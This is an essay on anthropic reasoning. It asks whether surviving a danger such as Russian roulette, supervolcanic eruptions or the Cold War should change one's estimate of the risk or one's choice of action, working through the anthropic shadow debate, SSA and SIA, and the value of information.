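# When surviving a risk should change what you believe and when it should change what you do

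## Two questions a survivor can ask

Reasoning from survival means drawing conclusions about a danger from having lived through it. Philosophers, decision theorists and people who study catastrophes all reason this way, but they disagree about when it is sound. Their usual example is Russian roulette, in which a player spins the cylinder of a partly loaded revolver, points the gun at her own head and pulls the trigger. Suppose a woman has done this three times, spinning the cylinder again each time, and survived. She does not know how many bullets the gun holds. She can ask whether the gun is safer than she thought, and whether to pull the trigger again.

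One question is about belief and the other is about action. People often assume that answering one settles the other, and much of the dispute over what survivors can learn comes from this assumption.

### The survivor's arithmetic

Suppose somebody else loaded the revolver, and the woman knows only that it has six chambers and holds either one bullet or three. She thinks the two equally likely, so she gives each a probability of 50%. This is her *prior*, the probability she gives to a claim before an observation. She then pulls the trigger three times and gets an empty chamber each time. If there is one bullet, her chance of surviving each pull is 5/6, so her chance of surviving all three is 5/6 × 5/6 × 5/6, or about 58%. If there are three bullets, it is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5%. These two figures are *likelihoods*. A likelihood is the probability of the actual observation if a given hypothesis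 is true.

She applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, by multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results so they add up to one. This gives the one-bullet hypothesis a *posterior*, or probability after the observation, of 82%. The change from 50% to 82% is an *update*. Her estimate of the chance that the next pull kills her drops from 33% to 23%.

So the gun does look safer. Whether she should go on also depends on what she stands to gain and lose. *Utility* is a number for how much an outcome matters to someone, and the *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose refusing has a utility of 0, dying has a utility of −100, and someone offers her a reward for exactly one more pull. (−100 is far too mild for one's own death, but it keeps the numbers small. Making death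 worse would raise the rewards below in proportion.) Before her three survivals, she should have accepted only a reward above 50. Now she should accept any reward above about 29.

Whether the update changes what she should do therefore depends on the reward. If the reward is 10, she should refuse both before and after the update. If it is 60, she should accept in both cases. If it is 40, the expected utility of the pull rises from about −7 to about +8, so she should have refused before but should accept now. This last case is a *change of action*, meaning that the best action after the observation differs from the best action without it.

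Acting differently after surviving need not mean changing strategy. A *strategy* is a full plan that specifies what to do after each possible observation, such as "refuse 40 at the start, but accept it after three survivals." A woman who follows this strategy refuses 40 at the start and accepts it in the fourth round without revising her plan.

If she had only ever been offered 40 a round and had judged each offer on its merits, she would have refused the first round and never reached the fourth. Somebody must have paid her more for earlier rounds, or made her play.

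Surviving can also change what someone should believe long before it changes what she should do. In *Learning Russian Roulette*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a player earns a dollar for each round she plays with a revolver holding one bullet. She remembers surviving many rounds and seeing about a sixth of other people's rounds end in death. Either she runs the same risk as everyone else or, for some unknown reason, she alone is immune. Each survival favours immunity by six to five. If she starts by giving immunity one chance in a million, she should think it more likely than not after 76 survivals. But if she values her life at ten million dollars, a dollar is not worth the remaining risk until she has survived about 155 rounds. Between those points, she should believe that she is probably immune and still refuse to play.

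The poster thinks the survivor should refuse to play again however many rounds she has survived, and sees it as a flaw in the standard rules that following them would eventually lead her to face the gun again. One commenter replied that real people will not face this problem because they would never play the first few rounds.

### Selection effects

The reasoning so far treats survival as an ordinary observation. That may be a mistake, since the woman could hardly have observed anything else.

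A *selection effect* is a process that determines which observations can reach the observer. Most selection effects have nothing to do with death. *Observer selection effects*, a set of notes by Sandberg from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives several everyday examples. If Sandberg asked his friends what languages they speak, English and Swedish would be far more common in their answers than in the world as a whole. Someone who repeatedly chooses at random between two queues, one twice as slow as the other, will spend two-thirds of her waiting time in the slow one, which partly explains why one's own queue always seems to be the wrong one. In the famous example, Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked for the American military in the Second World War, considered the bullet holes in planes that had come back from combat and advised putting armour where there were no holes, because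 planes hit in those places had not come back.

A selection effect is *anthropic* when it works through the observer's own existence. It would be anthropic for a pilot counting the holes in the plane he has just landed, but not for Wald, who would have been at his desk whichever planes returned. The word comes from the anthropic principle, which holds that what we expect to observe must be compatible with our existence as observers, so we should not expect to find ourselves in air at 10,000 kelvin. Burock's *Antropocentric Bias* credits the physicist Brandon Carter with first stating the principle explicitly, in 1974. LessWrong's index page on the subject, *Anthropics*, defines the field as the study of how the bare fact that we succeed in observing something is evidence about the world, whatever we observe.

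Sandberg applies the idea to planets. To illustrate his model, suppose a disaster strikes 50 of 100 planets, and only 5 of those 50 remain habitable. Observers then appear on 55 planets. If they pooled their fossil records, they would find a disaster in 5 of 55 histories, or about 9%, when the true rate was 50%. They would find an even lower rate if the disaster had left fewer planets habitable.

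This is the basis of the *anthropic shadow*, the disputed claim that past records understate deadly risks because no one is left to record the worst outcomes. Sandberg, who had published on it with Milan Ćirković and Nick Bostrom in 2010, concludes that our ancestors' survival of at least five mass extinctions is no evidence that we will be as lucky in future. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, starts from the undisputed part of the claim. We could not discover in our own past a catastrophe that had permanently wiped out life on Earth, because we would not be here to discover it.

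The arithmetic about the planets is correct, but it describes a count pooled across many survivors. It doesn't settle what one survivor should conclude from her own history about the danger she came through.

### The exchange of 2023

The argument that separated the two questions took place on LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov's *No Anthropic Evidence*, which LessWrong dates to September 2012, was a forerunner, but the argument began in earnest with Christopher King's *Anthropically Blind* on 29 June 2023 and Jessica Taylor's *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* on 27 July 2023.

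King and Taylor both held that survival should change beliefs. King argued that anyone planning for a danger would plan to learn from surviving it in the ordinary way, so a survivor who declines to learn is departing from the plan she would have chosen. Taylor analysed a world that survives a cold war under the two main rival rules for reasoning from one's own existence, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA), and found that survival should lower the estimate of risk under both. Toby Crisford separately argued against the anthropic shadow in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, using an analogy in which the colour of a planet's sky replaces survival.

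Another LessWrong author, dr_s, then set out to defend the anthropic shadow against King, using a game in which nobody dies. Each pull of the trigger either earns the player a reward or destroys a valuable vase and ends the game. dr_s called this Chinese Roulette, but we will call it the vase game. dr_s argued that a player who is still in the game can only have seen empty chambers, so she cannot learn anything from them.

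Readers objected that twenty empty chambers in a row plainly show that the gun is mostly empty. In reply, dr_s wavered between two positions. The first, from the original post, was that a player still in the game gets no information with which to revise her prior. The second, weaker position was that she may feel safer and safer, and may even be right, but it does her no good, because if the game was worth starting she would have continued anyway, and if it wasn't, she will never learn that from a run of empty chambers. One exasperated reader answered that this is not unusual, since changed probabilities often don't change a choice.

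In the most helpful comment, a reader noticed that King and Taylor were talking about belief updates while dr_s was talking about strategy, which everyone in the thread took to mean roughly what the player does next. Both could be right, because a player can grow more confident with every empty chamber even though she would have kept playing regardless.

That is correct, but it reconciles King and Taylor only with the weaker of dr_s's two positions. The stronger one contradicts them, and the same commenter found it absurd that a hundred empty shots should leave a player no more confident than before. The meaning of "anthropic shadow" had also changed along the way, which added to the confusion. King was attacking a way of forming beliefs, and he accepted the truism that nobody has experience of situations in which they died. At least some of the time, dr_s was defending a limit on what a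 player can do with her experience.

The commenter also distinguished *voluntary play*, which is taking a repeated risk by choice, from *forced play*, which is having to take it whatever one would have chosen. Suppose a woman should stay out of the game given her prior, but she is forced to play five rounds and the chamber is empty each time. Given her posterior, she may now do better to play, so surviving has changed what she should do, as it did for the woman with the offer of 40. The commenter thought such cases highly relevant to existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and dr_s more or less conceded the point.

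### Four cases

The commenter also proposed that a change in what you should do implies an update in your beliefs, but that you can update without any change in what you should do. The second claim is right, but the first does not always hold, because the best action depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities, and the stakes can change while the probabilities stay the same.

The possibilities are easier to see in an example where nobody is in danger. A man leaving the house is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it is 1 unit of bother and getting soaked is 5, so he should take it whenever the chance of rain is above 20%.

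| His probability of rain | His best action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | He thought 10%, then sees black cloud over the hills and thinks 60%. He takes the umbrella he would have left behind. |
| Changes | Stays the same | He thought 60%, then hears a forecast that moves him to 90%. He would have taken the umbrella anyway. |
| Stays the same | Changes | He thinks 10% throughout, but notices that he has put on suede shoes. A soaking would now cost him 20, so the umbrella is worth taking at anything above 5%. |
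| Stays the same | Stays the same | He thinks 10%, and a second website turns out to have copied its forecast from the first. He leaves the umbrella at home. |

The man in suede shoes has learned which shoes he is wearing, but the table tracks only the probability that it will rain. Anyone who uses the table has to specify which claim it is tracking. For a survivor, that is normally a claim about how dangerous the thing she survived is. On that reading, a willing player of the vase game who sees another empty chamber belongs in the second row, and a person forced to play can end up in the first.

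Suppose the man instead sees the black cloud from his train, after leaving his umbrella at home. His probability of rain rises just as much as it would have on the doorstep, but he can no longer take the umbrella. A *useful update* is one that makes a different action best while there is still a choice to make. The vase game has the same problem, because the only observation that could persuade a willing player to stop is the shot that breaks the vase.

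## How far surviving should change your estimate of the danger

In the revolver example, seeing three empty chambers raised the woman's confidence that the gun held only one bullet from 50% to 82%. Many thoughtful people would say she should not make that update. They argue that if the gun had fired, she would not be alive to think about it, so whenever she does think about it, she is certain to find that she survived. An observation that was certain to come out one way, on their view, is not evidence about whether the gun is safe.

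Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, apply this reasoning to planets. Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, and one might infer that events which sterilise planets must be extremely rare. They reject the inference, because observers can never find anything except that their own species has lasted until the moment they look. In a shorter version, published in *Nature*, they add that if observers take at least 4.6 billion years to arise, Earth's survival for that long does not even let us rule out, with 99% confidence, that something sterilises a typical region of space every thousand years. (They did not believe that space is so dangerous. They argued from the late date of Earth's formation that such events are rare.)

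Our survival of the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous, because a safe war is by definition more likely to leave survivors than a dangerous one. When Stuart Armstrong asked seven people whether this was so, five got it wrong, in his view. In *Anthropics made easy?*, he explains that people start from the true statement that if we are having this conversation, humanity survived, however dangerous the war was. That makes survival certain given the conversation, but he had asked how probable it is that the war was safe given that we survived, which depends on how likely survival was in each kind of war.

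### The prisoner and the firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie gave the standard counterexample to the view that you can learn nothing from surviving. A prisoner faces a firing squad of good marksmen, who all fire and all miss. She could not have lived to observe any other outcome, but she would be foolish not to look for an explanation, and the obvious one is that they meant to miss.

Suppose each of five marksmen misses by accident one time in ten. Before they fire, the prisoner thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have agreed to spare her. The chance of five accidental misses is 1 in 100,000, whereas an agreement makes five misses certain. After all five miss, she should think an agreement about 100 times as likely as an accident.

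If she instead takes "I am alive" for granted before comparing the two explanations, her survival is certain under both, so her probability of an agreement stays at one in a thousand. A guard watching from the wall, who started with the same prior, is now 99% sure of an agreement. The prisoner and the guard could tell each other everything they know and still disagree, and her estimate seems hard to defend.

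Leslie told the story in a debate about whether the constants of physics are fine-tuned for life. Another philosopher, Elliott Sober, had argued that a selection effect invalidates any inference from fine-tuning to a designer. In *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, Weisberg (2005) replies that Sober's view would also rule out plainly correct inferences in ordinary cases, and attributes the mistake to confusion about what to treat as background when calculating likelihoods. *Leslie's Firing Squad Can't Save the Fine-Tuning Argument*, a LessWrong post, resists the step to cosmology, rejecting both fine-tuning and the notion of an observation selection effect. But one can accept the prisoner's reasoning without having an opinion about the constants, because the prisoner was alive before the shots and had a prior about the marksmen, while nobody existed before the constants of physics.

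### The overconfidence formula

The argument for the anthropic shadow is more exact than the thought that survivors could only have seen themselves survive. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) gave a formula for the supposed error in survivors' estimates of the danger, and *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) built on it.

Their model concerns one kind of catastrophe and one stretch of the past. The example is a supervolcanic eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra, which some researchers think cut humanity to about a thousand people 74,000 years ago. Let P be the probability that such an eruption happens during the stretch, and Q the probability that humanity survives it. People alive today can have two kinds of history behind them. Either there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − P, or there was one and humanity came through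 it, which has probability PQ. So the probability that an eruption happened, given that we are here, is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

This is never more than P. Dividing P by it gives what Ćirković and his co-authors call the overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

In Ćirković and colleagues' example, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the same values as in the earlier example of 100 planets. The probability of an eruption in our past is then 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11, and η is 5.5. They conclude that the actual probability of such an eruption is 5.5 times our initial estimate.

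The parameter grows as the catastrophe gets deadlier, without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues infer that we should not trust the historical record at all when estimating the likelihood of an event nobody could survive. They apply this to an argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees, who had said that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at far higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues don't find this record reassuring, because nobody would be here to cite it if a cosmic ray had destroyed the Earth.

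### What the 5.5 measures

The algebra is correct, but it starts from a known risk, while someone estimating a risk has to work it out. In the example, P is given as 0.5, and survivors who know this should expect to find an eruption in their past 1 time in 11. A geologist instead has found eruptions in 1 of 11 past periods and wants to know P.

Thomas shows that these two problems have different answers. His main character, Jack, lives on Earth after many generations have passed. Jack knows how deadly eruptions are but not how often they happen, and he reads the geological record to find out. If he knew neither, the problem would be harder, and near misses would matter more. Thomas argues in general terms, but a small case with the same numbers shows how the argument works.

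Say Jack looks back over 11 periods and finds one eruption, which life survived. Life had a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. He is comparing two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption in each period. The first is that it is 1 in 11, the rate in the record. The second is that it is 1 in 2, which is that rate multiplied by a correction factor of 5.5.

| What Jack learns | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Which it favours |
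|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 9.9% | 39% | 1 in 2, by about 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

Long survival is evidence of a low eruption rate, because frequent eruptions would almost certainly have killed everyone by now. Once Jack takes survival for granted, the record is evidence of a higher rate than the one he observes, because people are most likely to survive in histories with few eruptions. Given survival, the rate that best fits the record is exactly 1 in 2. But Jack has to count both the fact of survival and the record given survival, and together they support the rate he sees in the rocks.

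Jack would get exactly the same result if he ignored death altogether and treated the eruptions like heads in a series of coin flips. One head in 11 flips favours a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a 1 in 2 chance by about 72 to 1. Survival makes no difference to the comparison because, given one eruption, life had a 10% chance of coming through it on either hypothesis.

So the 5.5 is the correction Jack would need if he had ignored the evidence in the top row of the table. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes by reading a test result without considering how common the disease is. He also admits that he finds it hard to work out exactly what Ćirković and colleagues are claiming. That seems fair, since they never say whose initial estimate they mean in the passage about the 5.5.

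If nobody could survive an eruption, Jack is sure to find none in his past. Thomas compares this to seeing a coin land tails a thousand times. One should become confident that the chance of heads is close to zero, although zero itself is probably a slight underestimate. The possibility of such an underestimate may be the part of the anthropic shadow argument that is correct. Trammell, commenting on Thomas's paper, points out that anyone who sets the chance of an unobserved event at its past frequency, zero, must be underestimating it, and that the same applies to rain in a place where it has never rained.

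A clean record is still strong evidence only against high rates of disaster. Ćirković and colleagues observe that we could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years, because we would not be here to look. If such asteroids struck once every 100,000 years on average, the chance of a million years without one would be about 1 in 22,000, so our survival is strong evidence against that rate. But that chance would be about 90% if they struck once every ten million years and nearly 100% if they struck once every billion years, so our survival hardly helps us distinguish between those two rates.

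### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

A defender of the anthropic shadow will say that Jack cannot use the top row of the table, since he could not have found that life had died out. Thomas answers by adding a second observer, Jill, who lives at the same time as Jack but studies the Earth from Mars, in a population that faces no risk of extinction. If an eruption had ended life on Earth, she would have seen it. The objection therefore doesn't apply to Jill, and she can treat the survival of life on Earth as ordinary evidence that eruptions are rare.

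Jack and Jill can share what they know until they agree on the whole history of both planets, how deadly eruptions are, and the fact that both of them exist. The only thing they cannot share is Jack's knowledge that he is Jack and Jill's knowledge that she is Jill. Given everything they share, each of them was equally likely to be either person, whatever the true rate of eruptions. Learning which one he is therefore gives Jack no evidence about the rate, so he should believe the same thing about it as Jill.

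Thomas argues that Jack, like Jill, could not have known without looking that no eruption had ended life on Earth. To work that out, Jack would first have to know that he lives on Earth, and for all he could tell in advance, he might have been Jill.

A stronger objection is that eruptions affect how many people ever live, and on some theories that number matters to what each of them should believe. Suppose a man knows that he exists but not who he is. Learning his identity would favour worlds with few people, where he had a better chance of being that person. If eruptions reduce the population, he cannot match his confidence to the known chance of an eruption both before and after he learns who he is. Thomas thinks people should match their confidence to known chances in ordinary situations, where they know who they are, and should not worry about what follows for someone in this bizarre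 one. He rightly expects this to be controversial, but it seems worth accepting so that we can reason about a coin without first asking how many people its result will create.

Oxford's Global Priorities Institute released Thomas's paper as a working paper in September 2024, and no journal appears to have published it. Most of the replies are on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Thomas persuaded several readers who had taken the anthropic shadow for granted. The most instructive objection came from Will Howard, who imagined Jack drawing balls from a jar, with replacement, and losing the game as soon as he draws a red one. Any Jack still playing has therefore seen no red balls. Howard concluded that the surviving Jacks' evidence misleads them in a predictable direction and that they should stick with their priors.

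He changed his mind after another commenter questioned him and he wrote a simulation. To see why, suppose 1,000 Jacks have jars in which 5% of the balls are red, and another 1,000 have jars in which 20% are red. After ten draws, about 599 of the Jacks with the safer jars are still playing, compared with about 107 of those with the more dangerous jars. A surviving Jack who updates in the ordinary way will be 85% confident that he has a safer jar, and 85% of surviving Jacks do. The game removed unlucky players from both groups, but it removed far more from the group with the dangerous jars, and the ordinary update already accounts for that.

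### The Cold War under two rules

Taylor tested the anthropic shadow against both rival rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if someone had picked a universe at random according to its prior probability and then picked you at random from its observers. The self-indication assumption (SIA) also weights each universe in proportion to how many observers it contains.

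SSA and SIA lead to different conclusions about the *doomsday argument*. Suppose it is equally likely that a billion or a trillion humans will ever live, and you know that you are the 45-millionth. Under SSA, you should favour the smaller total by a thousand to one, because you were a thousand times as likely to have that place in it. Under SIA, the larger total starts with a thousandfold advantage, which cancels this out and leaves the two equally likely. However, *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) argues that giving extra weight to populous universes does not get rid of the doomsday argument, and puts the annual risk of a global catastrophe above 0.2%.

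Taylor worked through the case of a universe with a single inhabited world and found that SSA does not support the anthropic shadow there. SSA's gloomier results might suggest that it would, and Taylor had expected it to, at least in this case.

In her model, a cold war would have either a 99% chance of killing everyone (high latent risk) or a 10% chance (low latent risk). The war may or may not happen, and all four combinations are equally likely. A billion people live before the time of the war, and another billion live after it unless the war kills everyone.

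| History | Prior probability | Share of its people who live after a cold war (for SSA) | Number of people who live after a cold war (for SIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, humanity survives the war | 0.25% | half | 1 billion |
| Low risk, humanity survives the war | 22.5% | half | 1 billion |
| The war kills everyone | 27.25% | none | none |
| No cold war | 50% | none | none |

You are living after a cold war, so only the histories in the top two rows are possible. Under SSA you multiply each prior by one half, and under SIA you multiply each by a billion. Either way, the odds favor low risk by 22.5 to 0.25, or 90 to 1. The probability of high latent risk drops to 1.1%.

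SSA and SIA differ before you take account of the war. Under SIA, the probability of high risk starts at 43.6% instead of 50%, because high-risk worlds have fewer people on average. But their final answers can differ only if the histories that are still possible have different populations, and here both have two billion people.

The size of the update depends on Taylor's invented figures. If the two possible risks had been 50% and 10%, survival would have favoured the lower one by only 9 to 5, and the probability that the higher one was correct would have fallen from 50% to about 36%. If they had been 2% and 1%, survival would have changed almost nothing. You learn a lot from surviving a danger only if you had seriously considered that it was very likely to kill you.

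Trammell gives an example in which SSA and SIA can give different answers. The yearly risk of extinction is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, with equal prior probability, and one person lives in each year. If the world can last at most two years, the person in the second year should give the higher risk a probability of about 36% under both rules. If it can last three years, the answer is about 40% under SSA and still 36% under SIA. The difference comes from the doomsday argument, since the person in the second year might have lived in the third. In all these cases, survival lowers the estimate from 50%.

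### The deadly coin

King's argument does not depend on choosing between SSA and SIA. He imagines a coin with "zero" on one side and "one" on the other. You think the coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land on zero. If it lands on one, you die. It has landed on zero seven times, and King asks how likely the next flip is to kill you.

Someone who thinks survival is uninformative will still give the coin a 50% chance of being fair, and so will put the risk at 1 in 4. King's answer is 1 in 258. If there are 256 players, half with harmless coins and half with fair ones, all 128 with harmless coins will reach the eighth flip, but on average only one of the 128 with fair coins will. A surviving player therefore has a 1 in 129 chance of having a fair coin. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing on one, so the risk is 1 in 258.

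To show that this answer is right, King has the player state, before each flip, the probability that it will be fatal. Her friend Timmy then gets cookies based on her accuracy, whether or not she lives. If she says p, he gets 1,000 × (1 − (p − x)²) cookies, where x is 1 if the flip is fatal and 0 if it is not. She does best for Timmy, on average, by stating the probability she really holds.

Now suppose she chooses her whole strategy before the first flip, including what to say if she sees seven zeros. There is a 1/2 chance that the coin is harmless and a 1/256 chance that it is fair but lands on zero seven times. Allowing for both, Timmy does best if she plans to say 1 in 258. Planning to say 1 in 4 would lose him about 30 cookies on average on that forecast alone. So even a believer in the anthropic shadow, planning ahead, would want her later self to ignore it.

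King generalises this with a thought experiment in which a player who would have died becomes a ghost, who still exists but can't do anything. All the outcomes and their values stay the same. The best strategy cannot change, because a ghost affects the world no more than a dead person does. But the player always exists in the ghost version, so her existence can't create a selection effect. If the best strategy doesn't need to account for the anthropic shadow in that version, it doesn't need to in the original game either.

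This is a strong argument about which probabilities to plan with. Someone who thinks these can differ from the probabilities you believe, as some people do in the Sleeping Beauty problem, could accept the strategy without accepting the belief. But in King's game the player only chooses a forecast, and it would be odd for her to announce 1 in 258 while privately believing 1 in 4.

### Survivors somebody went looking for

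In some cases we can learn nothing from survival. Thomas describes a man called David who seeks out ten people over 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence that the diet is good for the heart, because David could have found such people even if it were quite unhealthy. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had lived to 100, he would have excellent evidence.

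The same reasoning applies to fish. Sarah uses a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Normally this tells her little or nothing about smaller fish. But suppose she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. Then the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone cannot settle what she should believe. Burock (2025) argues in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* that this reasoning applies to anything a selection process might have picked out, not only to observers.

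If a thousand people each play three rounds of the revolver game, with either one bullet in every gun or three in every gun, about 579 will survive in the first case and 125 in the second. A reporter who asks around until she finds a survivor will succeed either way, so her probability that the guns hold one bullet should stay at 50% unless she notices how long the search took. If she had written down one player's name before the game and later found that player alive, it should rise to 82%.

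The survivor herself is like the player whose name the reporter wrote down, because nobody chose her for having survived. *How to Select Observers* (2020) makes much the same distinction between simply being an observer and being picked as one by an outsider, and finds that selection effects tend to arise in the second case.

You also learn nothing from survival if your estimate already accounts for it. A historian who judges how dangerous the Cold War was, knowing how it ended, may have already allowed for our survival. If so, she should not lower her estimate again because she is alive. One of Armstrong's readers thought this explained some of the disagreement, because people who say they learn nothing from survival may be imagining someone who already knows she survived and is then told again.

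### People who were not there beforehand

King's player exists before the first flip, so she can choose a strategy for what follows, but people born after a danger began could not have done so. Nobody alive today was around before the asteroid impacts and eruptions of the distant past, and King noted that the Cold War began before he was born. He was unsure what to do about such cases. For the Cold War, he fell back on the thought that it would be very unnatural to suppose that the world had changed at his birth.

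That is reasonable, but the comparison with Jill fits these cases better. Jack never existed before the eruptions either, but Thomas's argument only requires someone who has the same evidence and whose existence did not depend on the outcome.

Very large universes complicate this further. Suppose the cold war in Taylor's model happens on an enormous number of planets, which all share either the high risk or the low one. Some planets will survive even if the risk is high, and you live on one of the survivors. SIA still favors low risk by 90 to 1, because low risk leaves 90 times as many people living after the war. Under SSA, the ratio falls to about 48 to 1 if you count yourself as a random member of everyone who ever lives. It falls to 1 to 1 if you count yourself as a random member of only those who live after the war, because you were certain to find yourself after a war under either risk,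 so your survival is no evidence about which risk is real.

This is the only setting in which the anthropic shadow fully holds. The result depends on the *reference class*, the set of observers from which SSA tells you to treat yourself as a random pick. Crisford reached the same conclusion about catastrophes in general, and so did Trammell and Lukas Finnveden in their exchange about Thomas's paper. Neither Trammell nor Finnveden knew of anyone who had argued for a class that included only people at the same stage of history. Ćirković and colleagues never mention reference classes. The result also requires every planet to share the same risk. If some planets are dangerous and others safe, most of the people who live after a war will be on the safe ones, so even with the narrow class, your survival suggests that you are too.

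Armstrong took a different approach but met a similar difficulty. He proposed starting with a prior and updating only on the fact that a being like you exists somewhere. In a small universe this gives the ordinary answer. In a vast one, a being like you almost certainly exists somewhere whatever the risk, so you barely update. Armstrong has since marked that part of *Anthropics made easy?* as obsolete. He now thinks that no theory of anthropic probability works once a person has exact duplicates, which leaves the question to decision theory. One commenter who favoured a similar rule found it strange that local questions should depend on the size of the universe.

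It is strange, and anyone using the narrow reference class outside a toy model would also have to explain which aliens count as being at our stage of history, such as those whose planets are 4.5 billion years old or those who have had language for 100,000 years. Crisford points out that Bostrom, in *Anthropic Bias*, asks us to trust only anthropic conclusions that hold up when we vary the reference class within reason. Bostrom used that test against the doomsday argument, and the anthropic shadow, which he helped to name, also fails it.

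## When a changed belief changes the best action

A survivor who lowers her estimate of a danger has reason to act differently only if the new estimate is low enough that another option becomes better.

### The threshold between two actions

Suppose action A is better if some claim is true, and action B is better if it is false. Let G be the amount by which A beats B if the claim is true, and L the amount by which B beats A if it is false. If the claim has probability p, then A has the higher expected utility whenever pG is greater than (1 − p)L. The two actions are equally good at the *threshold probability*:

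p* = L / (G + L)

For the man deciding about his umbrella, G is 4 and L is 1, which gives the 20% threshold from earlier.

The woman with the revolver is offered 40 to pull the trigger once more. Pulling has an expected utility of 16.7 if the gun holds one bullet and −30 if it holds three, while refusing has a utility of 0. She should therefore pull only if she is more than 64% confident (30/46.7) that there is one bullet.

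| Empty chambers so far | Probability of one bullet | Expected utility of a pull for 40 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −6.7 | Refuse |
| 1 | 62.5% | −0.8 | Refuse |
| 2 | 73.5% | +4.3 | Accept |
| 3 | 82.2% | +8.4 | Accept |

Each empty chamber makes her more confident, but only the second changes what she should do. The first still matters, because without it the second would have raised her confidence to only 62.5%, and she should still have refused.

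If the reward is 10, pulling the trigger would be a bad bet even if she knew the gun held only one bullet, so no evidence about the number of bullets could make it worthwhile.

### What an observation is worth

The *value of information* is how much better one expects to do by choosing after an observation than by choosing without it. Write e for a possible result of the observation, a for an available action, and EU for expected utility. Then:

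value of information = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

The value of an observation is the average payoff from choosing the best action after seeing the result, minus the average payoff from the best action chosen without seeing it.

Suppose nobody has fired the revolver yet, and the woman has the offer of 40. A bystander volunteers to fire the gun three times at a wall, spinning the cylinder each time. There is a 35% chance that all three pulls land on empty chambers, in which case the offer becomes worth 8.4 to her and she should accept it. After any other result she should refuse. With the test she can expect 0.35 × 8.4, or about 2.9. Without it she would refuse and get 0, so she should pay up to about 2.9 for the test.

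With a reward of 60, she would accept without any test. The test is still worth about 3.8, but only because she should refuse if two or three of the shots hit the wall. With a reward of 10, the test is worth nothing.

### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer attacked the view that a probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence. On that view, the chance that a horse called Eclipse will win given only that the champion jockey is riding him is just as correct as the chance given everything the bettor knows. Ayer asked why anyone should then prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less.

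The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a three-page note. He proved that a free observation never lowers the expected utility of a choice, and raises it if some possible result would make a different action strictly better.

The proof is short. For each action a and result e, let

g(a, e) = Σₕ P(h) × P(e | h) × U(a, h),

where h runs over the hypotheses and U(a, h) is the utility of the action if h is true. This is the part of the action's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is e. Someone who chooses without looking has to pick one action for all the results, so the best she can do is maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e). Someone who looks first can pick a separate action for each result, and gets Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e). The second sum cannot be smaller, because whichever action was best without looking is still available after every result. It is larger only if some result makes another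 action better.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise total national income. It can impose a single tax regime on the whole country or choose the best one for each state. Choosing state by state can't produce a lower total, since the government could always choose the same regime everywhere.

Others had proved this before Good. The statistician L. J. Savage published a version in 1954, and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked one out in the 1920s, in two pages of notes that a journal printed as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes a similar argument that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published in 1931, shortly after a year's visit to Cambridge.

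Ramsey's version shows most clearly how the value of information depends on thresholds. He proved that if a person's expected payoff from her best action is plotted against her probability for some claim, the curve bends upwards. An observation with two possible results will either raise or lower her probability. Her expected payoff from observing first lies on the straight line between the points on the curve at those two new probabilities. This line runs above the curve, and the gap at her present probability is the value of observing.

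When there are only two actions, the curve consists of two straight lines that meet at the threshold. A gap appears only if the possible posteriors fall on both sides of the threshold. Ramsey, however, assumed that a person can adjust her action by degrees, in which case any relevant evidence shifts the best setting a little and is worth something. A woman who can only pull the trigger or refuse may have no use for a small update, but a government deciding how much to spend on fallout shelters could use almost any update about the risk of war.

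### When looking is not free

Ahmed and Salow note that looking is "free" only if it takes no time and forgoes no opportunities, as well as costing no money. Looking must also not change anything that the success of the available actions depends on. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the two of them need it. When Abbott asks whether he is sure it's dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago, which means they can no longer use it.

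Testing a revolver on one's own head has the same drawback. The woman can accept or refuse the offer whatever happens when the bystander fires at the wall, but if she fires at herself, she can use the result only if the chamber is empty. With 60 on offer, the wall test was valuable only because shots could have made her refuse, so the test is worth nothing when she is the target. With 40 on offer, finding three empty chambers would still be useful, but three unpaid pulls would carry an expected loss of about 65, and the information is worth only 2.9.

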